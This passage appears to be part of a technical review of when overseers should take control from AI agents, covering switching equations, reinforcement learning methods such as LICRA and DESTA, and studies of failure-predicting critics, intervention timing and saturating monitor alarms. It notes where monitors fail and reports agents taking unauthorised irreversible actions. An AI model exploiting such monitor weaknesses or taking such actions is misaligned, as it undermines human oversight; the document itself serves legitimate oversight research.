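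The formula also implies that checking reduces the effect of past errors only while it lasts. When the human hands control back, e drops to 0.01, and whatever remains of the filters acts at almost full strength again. The human can keep new errors out of the memory but can't clear the old ones, so part of a takeover is spent waiting for them to fade.

A real overseer may have a quicker option than a long takeover. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the history of models that don't reason before answering, past errors did less harm. The equivalent for a coding agent would be an impulse that deletes a wrong path from the agent's context and leaves the agent in control. If that works, many of the long takeovers in the simulation would be unnecessary.

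## Can the rule be learned when the dynamics are unknown?

Most of the calculations so far started from known probabilities. In the two-state example, the overseer knew that the agent goes astray with probability 0.1 per step, and Yan and colleagues trained their policy in a simulator whose rules they had chosen. Someone overseeing a new agent does not know these probabilities. With *reinforcement learning*, the overseer learns from experience instead, by trying the options, recording what follows and adjusting their estimate of what each option is worth.

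Suppose the overseer in the two-state example currently values a sound project under the agent at 5 and an astray one at 3. They leave the agent in control for a step, earn 1 and find the project still sound. From that step they calculate a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 they move their estimate for a sound project a tenth of the way there, from 5 to 5.05. If the project had gone astray, they would have calculated 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and lowered the estimate to 4.87. Over many steps, a sound project goes astray a tenth of the time, so the updates weight the two outcomes correctly without the overseer having to estimate the probability. This method is called *Q-learning*, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s.

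An overseer can learn what an astray agent does next only by leaving it in control, which loses about 4.41 per step in the example. A hundred such observations would lose about 441, about 60 times the value of the whole task under the best rule.

A good simulator avoids that loss. Ludkovski treats impulse control as two decisions, whether to act and which action to take, and learns both from simulated paths. The method works backwards from the deadline. At each time step, it simulates what follows from many starting states and fits a curve to the results, which gives the value of waiting in any state. To value an intervention, it searches the same curve for the best state to move to and subtracts the cost of moving there. The controller acts if the result is higher than the value of waiting.

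### Separating when from how

LICRA, the method in *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022), makes the same separation without using a simulator's equations. One policy proposes an action, and another decides whether to carry it out or do nothing.

The separation helps because every action has a fixed cost. A standard learner that controls a car's pedals usually draws its action from a bell curve, so it almost never picks exactly zero. A touch of 0.001 on the brake has the same fixed cost as an emergency stop, and the learner incurs that cost at nearly every step. A separate yes-or-no decision about whether to act lets it easily choose to do nothing. The other policy then only has to learn good actions for the states where acting is worthwhile.

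LICRA's version of the switching equation uses the *Bellman operator* T, which takes any estimate v of the value function and returns an improved one:

$$Tv(s)=\max\big\{\mathcal{M}Q(s),\;\;R(s,0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,0]\big\}$$

$$\mathcal{M}Q(s)=R(s,a)-c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$$

Here 0 means doing nothing, a is the best action according to the current estimates, and c is its cost. The main result is that T is a *contraction*, meaning that if two estimates differ by at most some amount, applying T once makes them differ by at most γ times that amount. This holds because both options multiply the future by γ, and taking the larger of two numbers can't widen the gap. Applying T repeatedly therefore leads to the true value function from any starting point.

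The overseer's switching equation doesn't multiply the value after a switch by γ, because a switch takes no time. The argument still works if the overseer treats a switch and the step after it as a single move. In the two-state example with K = 1, this brings an overseer who starts with all values at zero to within 0.01 of the true values after 63 rounds.

These rounds still use the probabilities. To remove them, Mguni and colleagues prove that a form of Q-learning converges to the right values with probability 1. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards a new target:

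$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[\max\big\{\mathcal{M}Q(s_t),\;R(s_t,0)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big\}-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The learning rate αₜ has to shrink at a suitable speed, and theorems of this type require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. The update as printed also still requires the model, because MQ contains an average over next states. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities would have to replace that average with observed outcomes.

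Once Q is known, the learner acts where MQ = Q. This rule is called the *obstacle condition*, and it holds exactly in the intervention region. Though correct in theory, the test is unreliable in practice because two learned numbers are almost never exactly equal. Directly comparing the value of acting with the value of waiting is more robust, because small errors then change the decision only where the two values are close.

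In their main experiments, Mguni and colleagues instead train a separate neural network to make the yes-or-no decision, using either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that rewards varied choices. The theorem covers a Q-learning rule, so it doesn't cover the pairs of trained networks that produced the scores below.

| Task | LICRA with PPO | PPO alone | LICRA with SAC | SAC alone |
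|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment portfolio | 26.40 | 19.60 | | |
| Motorway driving | 2.63 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Lunar Lander | 58.84 | 49.77 | 98.03 | 61.20 |

In the portfolio task, an investor has 75 chances to move money between a risky and a safe asset, and each move costs 1. The gap of 6.8 therefore equals the cost of about seven moves. In the driving task, each use of the pedals carries a fixed penalty. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. LICRA beats the matching standard method in each task, although LICRA with PPO scores slightly below plain SAC on the lander. The driving scores come from five training runs per method and the lander scores from six.

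Another driving test is more relevant to an overseer with little time. The car slows down unless the learner accelerates, and driving too slowly brings a small, medium or large penalty depending on the stretch of road. As the researchers raised the fixed penalty for accelerating, LICRA increasingly saved its actions for the stretch with the largest penalty for driving too slowly.

These tasks all test costly actions rather than oversight. When LICRA does nothing, the car coasts, but when an overseer does nothing, the AI agent stays in control. A human who takes over also chooses their own actions, so only the timing has to be learned, and part of LICRA's advantage disappears.

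### Putting the budget into the state

A team may allow an overseer only a fixed number of interventions per task. To enforce this limit, Mguni and colleagues add the number of interventions left, z, to the state. It starts at the budget n and falls by one with each intervention. If it drops below zero, every later step receives a large penalty −Δ instead of the usual reward. The enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the convergence results still hold, and the best policy depends on both s and z.

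In the two-state example, the values for at most n switches are values of this enlarged state. A human who has repaired the project should hand it back if two switches remain, but keep it if only one remains.

The penalty has to be large enough to enforce the budget. In the same example, an astray project loses 4 per step, so an overseer with no switches left would accept a penalty of 3 per step and break the budget. Making interventions impossible at z = 0 is simpler, if the system allows that. The budget also slows learning, because with ten interventions each original state becomes eleven, and the learner needs experience of all of them.

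### An overseer that replaces single actions

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, apply the same mathematics to overriding. A Task Agent pursues the reward for the task, and a Safety Agent can replace its action at any step for a fee c. The Safety Agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(-L(s_t,a_t)-c\,I_t\big)\Big],$$

where aₜ is the action that the system carries out, L measures safety violations, and Iₜ is 1 if the Safety Agent intervenes and 0 if it doesn't. Let a be the Task Agent's proposal and b the replacement. With v as the Safety Agent's value function, it should intervene when

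$$-L(s,b)-c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,b]\;\ge\;-L(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

(The paper prints the intervention operator with the task reward in place of −L, which doesn't fit the objective.) If the proposed action would lead to 3 units of expected harm, now and later, and the replacement to 0.5, the Safety Agent should intervene at any fee up to 2.5.

An overseer that sees each proposed action before it runs can block a command that would delete a database. Mguni and colleagues describe DESTA's intervention policy as seeing the proposed action, but their pseudocode gives the policy only the state. An overseer with only that input would have to rely on what the agent usually does in that state, not on the command the agent has just proposed.

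DESTA charges its fee c for every step of Safety Agent control, so a twelve-step takeover costs 12c, while the switching model charges twice the switching cost K however long the human stays. DESTA's state also doesn't include who was in control at the previous step. Its best rule therefore has no hysteresis band, and DESTA can't represent a person who needs ten minutes to read the log before doing anything useful.

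The fee is also the only thing that discourages needless interventions, because the Safety Agent gets no credit for progress on the task. Whoever sets the fee c is therefore still, in effect, trading safety against reward, although Mguni and colleagues present separating the two as a way to avoid that tradeoff.

The theorems resemble those for LICRA. For any fixed Task Agent, repeatedly applying the Bellman operator leads to the best intervention rule, Q-learning converges to that rule's values, and the obstacle condition determines when to intervene. The theorems don't cover a Task Agent that is learning at the same time, although some of the experiments include one.

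A larger gap between the proof and the program is that the program doesn't learn the obstacle rule. Mguni and colleagues report that the rule needs the optimal value functions, and that learning the rule and the values together was unstable. This is plausible, since the values depend on when the Safety Agent will intervene and the rule for intervening depends on the values, so an error in one changes the data for the other. They instead trained the intervention policy as a separate network, using SAC, with the negative of the harm and the fee as its reward. Good results for this network therefore don't confirm that the obstacle rule works when it has to be learned.

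Anyone reproducing the method should also check the sign of the fee. One passage adds c to the reward for intervening, which would give the network a bonus for every takeover, but the pseudocode subtracts it.

DESTA was tried on three small tasks:

- **A network of one-way routes.** The goal is worth 100, each step costs 5, and each node in an unsafe zone has a 50% chance of a safety cost of 100. DESTA learned the shortest safe route, worth 70, faster than every comparison method.
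- **Lunar Lander.** A violation meant drifting too far sideways. DESTA had the best score and the lowest safety cost.
- **Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares.** DESTA again had the lowest safety cost, and it intervened mostly near the start, where a wrong turn leads into danger.

On the first task, the comparison methods often went through the unsafe zone. A single unsafe node has an expected cost of 50, while the steps of the safe route cost 30 in total, so a method that used the full safety cost and learned well would have avoided the zone too. PPO and SAC used a scaled version of that cost, which may explain part of their failure.

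One experiment on the same task comes closest to overseeing an existing agent. The researchers first trained an agent on reward alone, which made it unsafe, and then trained a Safety Agent to oversee it. Together, the two agents solved the task safely. But the environment reported every violation as it happened, and a coding agent's overseer rarely gets such a signal.

### Learning which driver to trust

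*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the switching problem. At each step, a switching policy chooses whether the human or the machine will drive next, based on the state and who is driving now. The total cost is the sum of the harm on the road, a cost for each step of human control and a cost for each change of driver.

The model has two layers because a choice of driver affects the road only through what the driver does. The driver d picks an action a with probability p_d(a | s), and the road then moves to a new state with probability p(s′ | s, a). The algorithm estimates the two sets of probabilities separately. Before each drive, it takes four steps:

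1. Count how often each driver chose each action in each state, and what followed each action.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimated distribution, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.
3. Among all the probabilities within these margins, assume the ones that give the lowest cost.
4. Work backwards from the end of the drive to find the best switching policy under that assumption.

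The third step is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The algorithm tries a little-known driver if they might be good. If the driver does badly, the resulting data rules out that possibility.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the extra expected cost compared with the best switching policy, added up over all drives. With high probability, and apart from constants and logarithms, the regret after T steps is at most

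$$L\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

where L is the number of steps in a drive, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The bound is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. After 100 times as many steps, it is only 10 times as large, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

For one team, this bound is no better than UCRL2's, a general-purpose algorithm that learns the effect of each driver as a whole. Estimating the road and the drivers separately helps when several teams use similar roads, because the teams can share what they learn about the road while still estimating each driver separately. With ten teams and the numbers from the simulation, the main terms of the bound are about 43% of those for UCRL2.

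The simulation has a three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine learned to drive on roads without other cars, where it is nearly perfect. The simulated human misjudges obstacles at random but does better in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 drives of ten steps each, the algorithm learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human on busy ones. The algorithm's regret and UCRL2's both flattened out, while the regret of either driver alone grew linearly. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues attribute the linear growth to a lack of exploration. A simpler explanation is that a driver that never changes loses the same average amount on every drive.

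The curves are better evidence than the bound. The simulation has about 1,875 states, three actions and 200,000 steps, so the main term of the bound is 14.5 million. Even a driver who hit another car at every step would accumulate only 2 million in road costs. The bound falls below the worst-case total only in runs of more than 10 million steps.

Optimism is also a questionable principle for a safety system. After 1,000 drives, at a confidence level of 95%, the margins still allow any behaviour in a state where the driver has acted fewer than 40 times. With a coding agent, the algorithm would treat an untested agent as one that avoids the destructive command until observations contradicted this. It could have low average regret and still allow a disaster in the first week. An overseer who assumed the worst would avoid that, but might never leave the agent in control long enough to learn that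 it is reliable.

The analysis also assumes finitely many states, known costs and drivers who don't change their behaviour in response to the switching. No real person took part in the simulation.

### Later methods

LICRA, DESTA and the two-layer method are early results on small problems. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (Mguni, 2024) extends the LICRA theorems, including the one on budgets, to two players with opposite aims who are both penalized for acting. Other researchers have worked on learning the switching rule itself.

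The algorithm of Denkert and colleagues switches at random times. At each switch, it in effect subtracts the old mode's value and the fee from the learned value of the new mode, and makes that switch more likely if the result is positive. For a takeover, this result is D − K, so the algorithm pushes the policy towards satisfying the switching equation without using the probabilities.

They tested it on problems that dynamic programming can also solve, so they had reference values for comparison. For a power plant that switches on and off as the electricity price moves, the learned policy earned 146.0, compared with a reference value of 146.9. For a battery with three modes, the result was almost as close. But training on the power plant problem took more than 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 10,000 simulated samples. The samples also started from random prices and modes so that training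 would cover every situation. Nobody can do the same with a live project, because that would mean putting it into random states of disrepair to see what the agent does next.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-time reinforcement learning for optimal switching over multiple regimes*, address the problem that made DESTA unstable. They add a bonus for randomness to the objective, with weight λ. The best rate of takeover is then an explicit function of the values:

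$$\nu^*=\exp\Big(\frac{D-K}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The value function determines the rule, so there is no separate intervention network to train. With λ = 0.1, the takeover rate is 7.4 per unit of time when the advantage exceeds the fee by 0.2. When the advantage falls short of the fee by 0.5, there is about one takeover in 150 units of time. These occasional unprofitable switches allow continued learning about both modes. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches that of the original problem.

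Huang and colleagues learn in rounds. They compute the value of the present rule, insert it into the formula to get a new rule, and repeat. They prove that no round makes the value worse and that the error after n rounds is at most

$$C_1\,\frac{C_2^{\,n}}{n!}.$$

If C₂ were 5, the bound would be 26C₁ after five rounds, 2.7C₁ after ten and 0.00004C₁ after twenty. The proof assumes that each round computes the values exactly, but the learning algorithm approximates them with neural networks. It also assumes that the state moves continuously, which rules out sudden changes such as an agent deleting a database in one step. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) continues this line of work on learning to switch in continuous time.

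All of these methods need a reward or cost for every step. Xue, An and Yan use human feedback instead in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. A gating agent decides when to call a human, who then controls the robot or car for a fixed number of steps. The human says whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one. From these answers, the gating agent learns the long-term values of calling the human and of leaving the agent in control, and it calls the human when calling has the higher value.

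Xue and colleagues prove that the combined system performs worse than the better of the human and the agent by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the learned reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is between 0 and 100, so every policy meets the guarantee.

In simulated walking and driving, they report safer training and better final policies than with earlier methods. The human doesn't have to watch while the agent is in control, which saves effort, but people judge only the takeovers that the gating agent requested. If the gating agent misses a dangerous moment, the only correction comes from a reward model trained on stretches when the human was already in control.

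## Is a high predicted chance of failure a good reason to take over?

Many overseers use a simpler rule than the gating agent of Xue and colleagues. They predict only how likely the agent they oversee is to fail, and take over when that probability exceeds a threshold.

Whether this works depends on what a takeover does to the run. Suppose it rescues a run that would have failed with probability r, and ruins a run that would have succeeded with probability d. If the agent alone would fail with probability p, the takeover changes the chance of success by

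$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,\qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the break-even point is 0.6. At p = 0.5, a takeover would rescue 10% of runs and ruin 15%, so it would do harm even if the prediction were exactly right.

Fees for takeover and handback raise the break-even point further. If they total a fraction k of the value of a success, the break-even point becomes (d + k)/(r + d). In the example, fees of 5% raise it from 0.6 to 0.7, and with fees above 20% no takeover is worthwhile.

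### An accurate alarm that did harm

The break-even rule comes from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the task will fail. On new tasks, the critic gave a failing example a higher score than a succeeding one about 94% of the time. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. Neither response brings in a more capable controller, so the experiment tests interruptions more than takeovers by an expert.

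Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (assistant tasks that need the web and other tools) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They compared each agent alone with four versions of the system, each using one of the two responses and either raw or recalibrated predictions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic (four versions) |
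|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
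| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

The critic never improved results on the first two benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax's results by at least 25 points on each. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, the best version gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 4 points the experiment could reliably detect. Vasudev and colleagues write that no version did harm on ALFWorld, but their results include small drops for GLM and MiniMax.

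For Qwen on HotPotQA, interrupting the agent lowered success at all six thresholds tested. The best threshold gave 54%, compared with 57% for the agent alone. At its usual threshold the critic gave 51%, and interrupting equally often at random gave 49%, so the critic's accurate predictions added little.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that if the system intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by just 4 to 8 points. Comparing this ceiling with the actual results gives r and d for each agent. The figures below are for the version that undoes actions and uses recalibrated predictions.

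| Agent | Failing runs rescued (r) | Succeeding runs ruined (d) | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 18% | 49% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 46% | 81% | 36% |

All three agents fail less often than the break-even rate. Even an overseer with perfect foresight would repair fewer than one in five failures with these interventions. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points, more than the interventions would.

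Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. Undoing one early action often made an agent abandon a correct answer and start a needless search, which triggered more interventions until they reached the limit of three. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest not intervening in the first two steps.

They also propose a pilot test in which a team runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimates p, r and d, and deploys the system only if p is comfortably above the break-even point. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%, which put the break-even point at 82%. The intervention did produce gains in the full evaluation.

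This advice is sensible, but the formula adds less than it seems to. Within the pilot, "p exceeds d/(r + d)" is algebraically the same as "success went up", so the only prediction is that later tasks will resemble the pilot. The estimate of d can also be poor, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time will have only five or six successes in 50 tasks, too few to show reliably how often interventions turn a success into a failure.

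### Rescue or luck?

An agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without help, and the reverse also happens. Comparing one run with the critic and one without therefore attributes some of these chance differences to the critic, as rescued or ruined runs. They cancel out of the net change in success on average, but they inflate both r and d.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured the effect of luck in a simulated back office for an online shop. When they restarted failed runs at a random step and had the agent repeat its original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore score an intervention by how much better it does than a restart from the same step with the agent's original action.

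Interventions can do much better by this measure than the critic's warnings did. Five AI supervisors watched 87 runs, 62 of them heading for failure, and could replace one action per run just before an irreversible step such as a refund. They raised success in the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also interrupted runs that were heading for success 17 times in total, but this did almost no harm, so d and the break-even point before fees are both close to zero.

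Two differences from the earlier experiment probably matter. The supervisors proposed a specific replacement action instead of a general warning, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated consistently. An unnecessary look at an order in a shop's back office also does little damage. The values of r and d therefore depend on the intervention and the task as well as the agent, so a team can't copy them from someone else's experiment.

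### What the failure score leaves out

The break-even rule treats r and d as constants, but they can change during a run. For example, an agent looking in the wrong folder and one that has deleted the only copy of the data may both be certain to fail, but a person can rescue only the first.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the quantity that the overseer needs. Let h be the history of the run so far, and let Qₐ(h) be the expected value of choosing option a at that point, with all costs included. The *intervention advantage* is

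$$\tau(h)=Q_{\text{intervene}}(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h).$$

The failure probability describes only what happens if the agent continues, so it says nothing directly about the first term. (In the switching equation, the corresponding comparison is between the intervention operator and the value of waiting.)

Zhang and colleagues call a score *sufficient* if some rule that uses only the score picks a best option in every state, except for a set of states with probability zero. If the overseer can only continue or intervene, it must be able to tell from the score whether τ is positive. The failure probability p is sufficient if r and d are the same in every state, since τ then depends only on p, or if the intervention always works.

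When a score g is not sufficient, the loss is

$$\text{Gap}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_a(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q_a(h)\mid g(h)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the value of choosing while knowing the full history. The second is the value of choosing the best single option for each score.

For example, suppose an agent is certain to fail in two equally common situations. Success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and quitting is worth 0. Handing off to an expert subtracts 0.05, and each further step subtracts 0.01. In the first situation, the expert would succeed after ten steps, so handing off is worth 0.85. In the second, the expert would also fail after ten steps, so handing off is worth −1.15. The best policy is to hand off in the first situation and quit in the second, which is worth 0.425 on average. An overseer who sees only the failure probability has to treat the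 two situations alike, and the best they can do is quit both times, which is worth 0.

Most of this gap comes from the option to quit. Without it, letting the agent continue for ten more steps would be worth −1.10, and the overseer who sees only the score would hand off every time, averaging −0.15. The best policy would average −0.125, only 0.025 better. A high failure probability is therefore a better reason to take over when the overseer can't shut the agent down and a wasted takeover loses little value.

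#### Trying every option from the same point

Ordinary logs record only the option that someone chose, so they can't show the intervention advantage. Zhang and colleagues instead used *branching*. They recorded two small open models working on ALFWorld, picked points in those runs, and replayed each run to the chosen point, checking that every step matched. From each point, they tried all three options: letting the agent continue, handing off to the simulation's built-in expert, and quitting. A rule's *regret* is the average value it loses compared with the best of the three results.

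They then trained models that see only the history, since a live overseer can't try every option first. Most of the comparisons below use the same 26 inputs, the same type of model and the same method of choosing two thresholds. Only the quantity that the model learned to predict changes. (The last row needs a different decision rule because it uses two predictions.)

| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
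|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| The value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| The value of handing off | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of handing off, separately | 0.069 |

Changing the training label from failure to the value of handing off removed about four fifths of the regret. The intervention advantage did slightly worse because a single difference isn't enough to decide when to quit. An advantage of −0.05 could mean that both the agent and the expert would succeed, or that neither would.

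When the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A high score was therefore a good sign that the agent should not continue, but an overseer could not use it to choose between intervening and quitting. Stricter limits on false alarms would not have helped, because nearly all of these alarms were correct.

Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs with a score of 0.7 go on to fail. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence by fitting an S-shaped curve, the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. The curve changes the scores but keeps the runs in the same order, so a threshold can only split them in ways that were already possible. Calibration still matters to a team that calculates its threshold from the break-even formula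 instead of choosing it by trial, because the formula needs real probabilities.

The result depends on the expert. When the expert stopped after only two or three steps, the model that predicted the value of handing off did worse on average than the model that predicted failure. Only the model that predicted both values still did better than the failure predictor. An overseer whose interventions are brief or unreliable therefore needs estimates of both values.

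#### The live test

Zhang and colleagues then tested trained controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After a handoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took over for the rest of the task.

| Rule | Handoffs | Success | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Use predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Use predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.02 |

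The last controller succeeded more often than the one that used the predicted chance of failure, and it made about a quarter fewer handoffs. It also succeeded more often than handing off every task would have, so the stronger model must have failed on some tasks that the weaker agent would have completed.

The average values are less impressive. Quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.01, only 0.03 below the best controller, partly because a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. Zhang and colleagues also note that the test can't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of better decisions to quit.

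The advantage was much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening meant having the same model check its work and answer again. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It fell from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotPotQA, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the intervention rarely helps, a better rule for choosing when to use it can't reduce regret much.

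To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer with the correct one and retrained the controllers. The advantage over using predicted failure rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA. When intervening always works, the overseer only needs to know the probability of failure, p. Intervening is worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p, so the overseer should intervene whenever p exceeds 1/15. This test therefore can't show that p leaves out something the overseer needs, and the remaining differences must come from how well each controller estimates and uses p.

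Collecting the extra branches roughly doubled the time needed for each training example. In a separate experiment with four options, using only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit. The method also needs a task that someone can copy and replay, which is a harder requirement to meet. A team can copy a coding agent's files, but it can't find out what would have happened if the agent had not emailed a customer.

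### The value of one intervention and the value of many

The value of an intervention depends on what happens after it. In Zhang and colleagues' live test, the stronger model finishes the task, so the overseer has no further decisions to make. When control returns to the agent, the overseer may have to intervene again, so the value of the first intervention depends on the rule for later ones.

In the earlier example of an agent that can go astray, handing back a sound project is worth 6.19 if the overseer can take over again whenever necessary, but −14.68 if nobody can intervene again. An overseer who learned only from handbacks with no later intervention would therefore reject the best policy.

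Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied the single-intervention case in chess, with the AI overriding the human. If the AI can replace only one move, the best replacement a in position s is the one that maximises

$$\Delta(s,a)=Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)-V^{\pi_H}(s),$$

where π_H is the way the human plays. V is the human's expected result without help, and Q is the expected result if the AI plays a and the human plays the rest of the game. The best move for a perfect player may be a poor choice, because it can lead to a position that the human can't handle. Choosing when to use the one intervention is an optimal stopping problem, since the AI doesn't know what positions will come later.

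A model trained on 256 million positions from human games estimated these values. In simulations with one intervention, its choices won over 2% more often than those of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, for players rated 800, and about 0.3% more often for players rated 2400. Stockfish did better once the AI replaced more than about half of the weaker players' moves, or more than about 5% of the stronger players' moves. The more often the AI intervenes, the less the rest of the game resembles the human play assumed in estimating these values.

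In a study with 20 people and 600 games, the human-aware moves also beat Stockfish's for players rated below 2000, but not for stronger players. The researchers had selected positions where their model predicted a large difference, so the study doesn't show how much such help would add in ordinary games. An overseer who repairs one step of an agent's work and then leaves should likewise choose a repair that this agent can build on, because a redesign that works better for an expert might still lead the agent to fail.

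#### When to stop overriding

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a controller trained on single interventions can do harm when it intervenes repeatedly. Their controller tells a tool-using agent what kind of action to take next: ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. To train it, they copied the situation at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted kind of action for one turn, and let the original agent finish the task. Each training label therefore measures the effect of one override followed by no others.

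When the controller could override throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark score was 0.071 lower than with the agent alone. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The override rate fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.034 higher than with the agent alone.

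They also varied the number of identical proposals before control returns. These are the results on 89 groups of tasks that the controller had not seen:

| Identical proposals before control returns | Override rate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.007 |

The pattern fits the idea that values estimated for a single intervention become misleading as overrides accumulate, but noisy labels could also explain it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A controller trained on such labels might make many bad overrides even if no other override followed. Liu and colleagues also could not show that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar number of overrides.

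The higher score doesn't mean the agent became safer. In every evaluation of the improved system where Liu and colleagues report irreversible actions without the required authorisation, these actions were more common than before.

An overseer limited to one intervention can use it too early. In Canale and Soulis's live test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recognised when runs were in trouble, intervening in all 62 failing runs, and raised success by 31 points. When it instead saw each complete run and knew that the run had failed, its corrections raised success by 45 points. In the live test it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent could then still make its mistake later, when the overseer had no intervention left.

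### Alarms that stay on and limits that stop good runs

Some overseers use a running measure of trouble instead of a predicted probability of failure. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested a "frustration" score that rises when a coding agent meets errors or repeats itself. On five recorded runs, three alarms based on this and similar scores went off on 39% to 83% of all actions. Once the frustration score crossed its threshold, it stayed above it until the end of the run.

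Modgil first attributed the constant alarms to agents that never recover from difficulty, but later corrected this explanation. The monitor had no rule that could lower the score after a recovery, and a fault had disabled the score's gradual decay. The alarms therefore resulted from how the monitor worked and are not evidence about the agents.

In a follow-up, *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) switched the decay on and replayed 20 runs with different intervals between actions. With a half-life of 150 seconds, the alarm stayed on in every run when actions came one second apart. When they came a minute apart, the score crossed the threshold in only one run. The alarm did not reliably pick out a few important moments at any interval.

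A simpler monitor that Modgil also tested shows why. Each error adds 0.15 to a score with the same half-life, and the alarm goes off at 0.7. If an agent acts once a minute and *every* action fails, the score levels off at

$$\frac{0.15}{1-2^{-60/150}}\approx 0.62,$$

so the alarm never goes off. If the agent acts every second and a tenth of its actions fail, the score keeps rising until it passes the threshold. An overseer can avoid this by making the score decay per action instead of per second. The error filters of Yan and colleagues also decay with time, so a fixed threshold on one of them would have the same weakness if the agent's speed changed.

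Another remedy is an alarm that goes off only when the score rises past the threshold, with a hysteresis band to prevent repeats. In Modgil's tests, it went off at most three times per run, but the alarms still did not coincide with the moments people had marked.

Language models did not match them well either. Modgil asked several models to judge each action in a 56-action run. The smallest never called for an intervention. Larger models did, but their best score in the detailed results was 0.22 on a scale where 1 means that they flagged exactly the same actions as a human annotator. (The paper's abstract gives a range of up to 0.40.)

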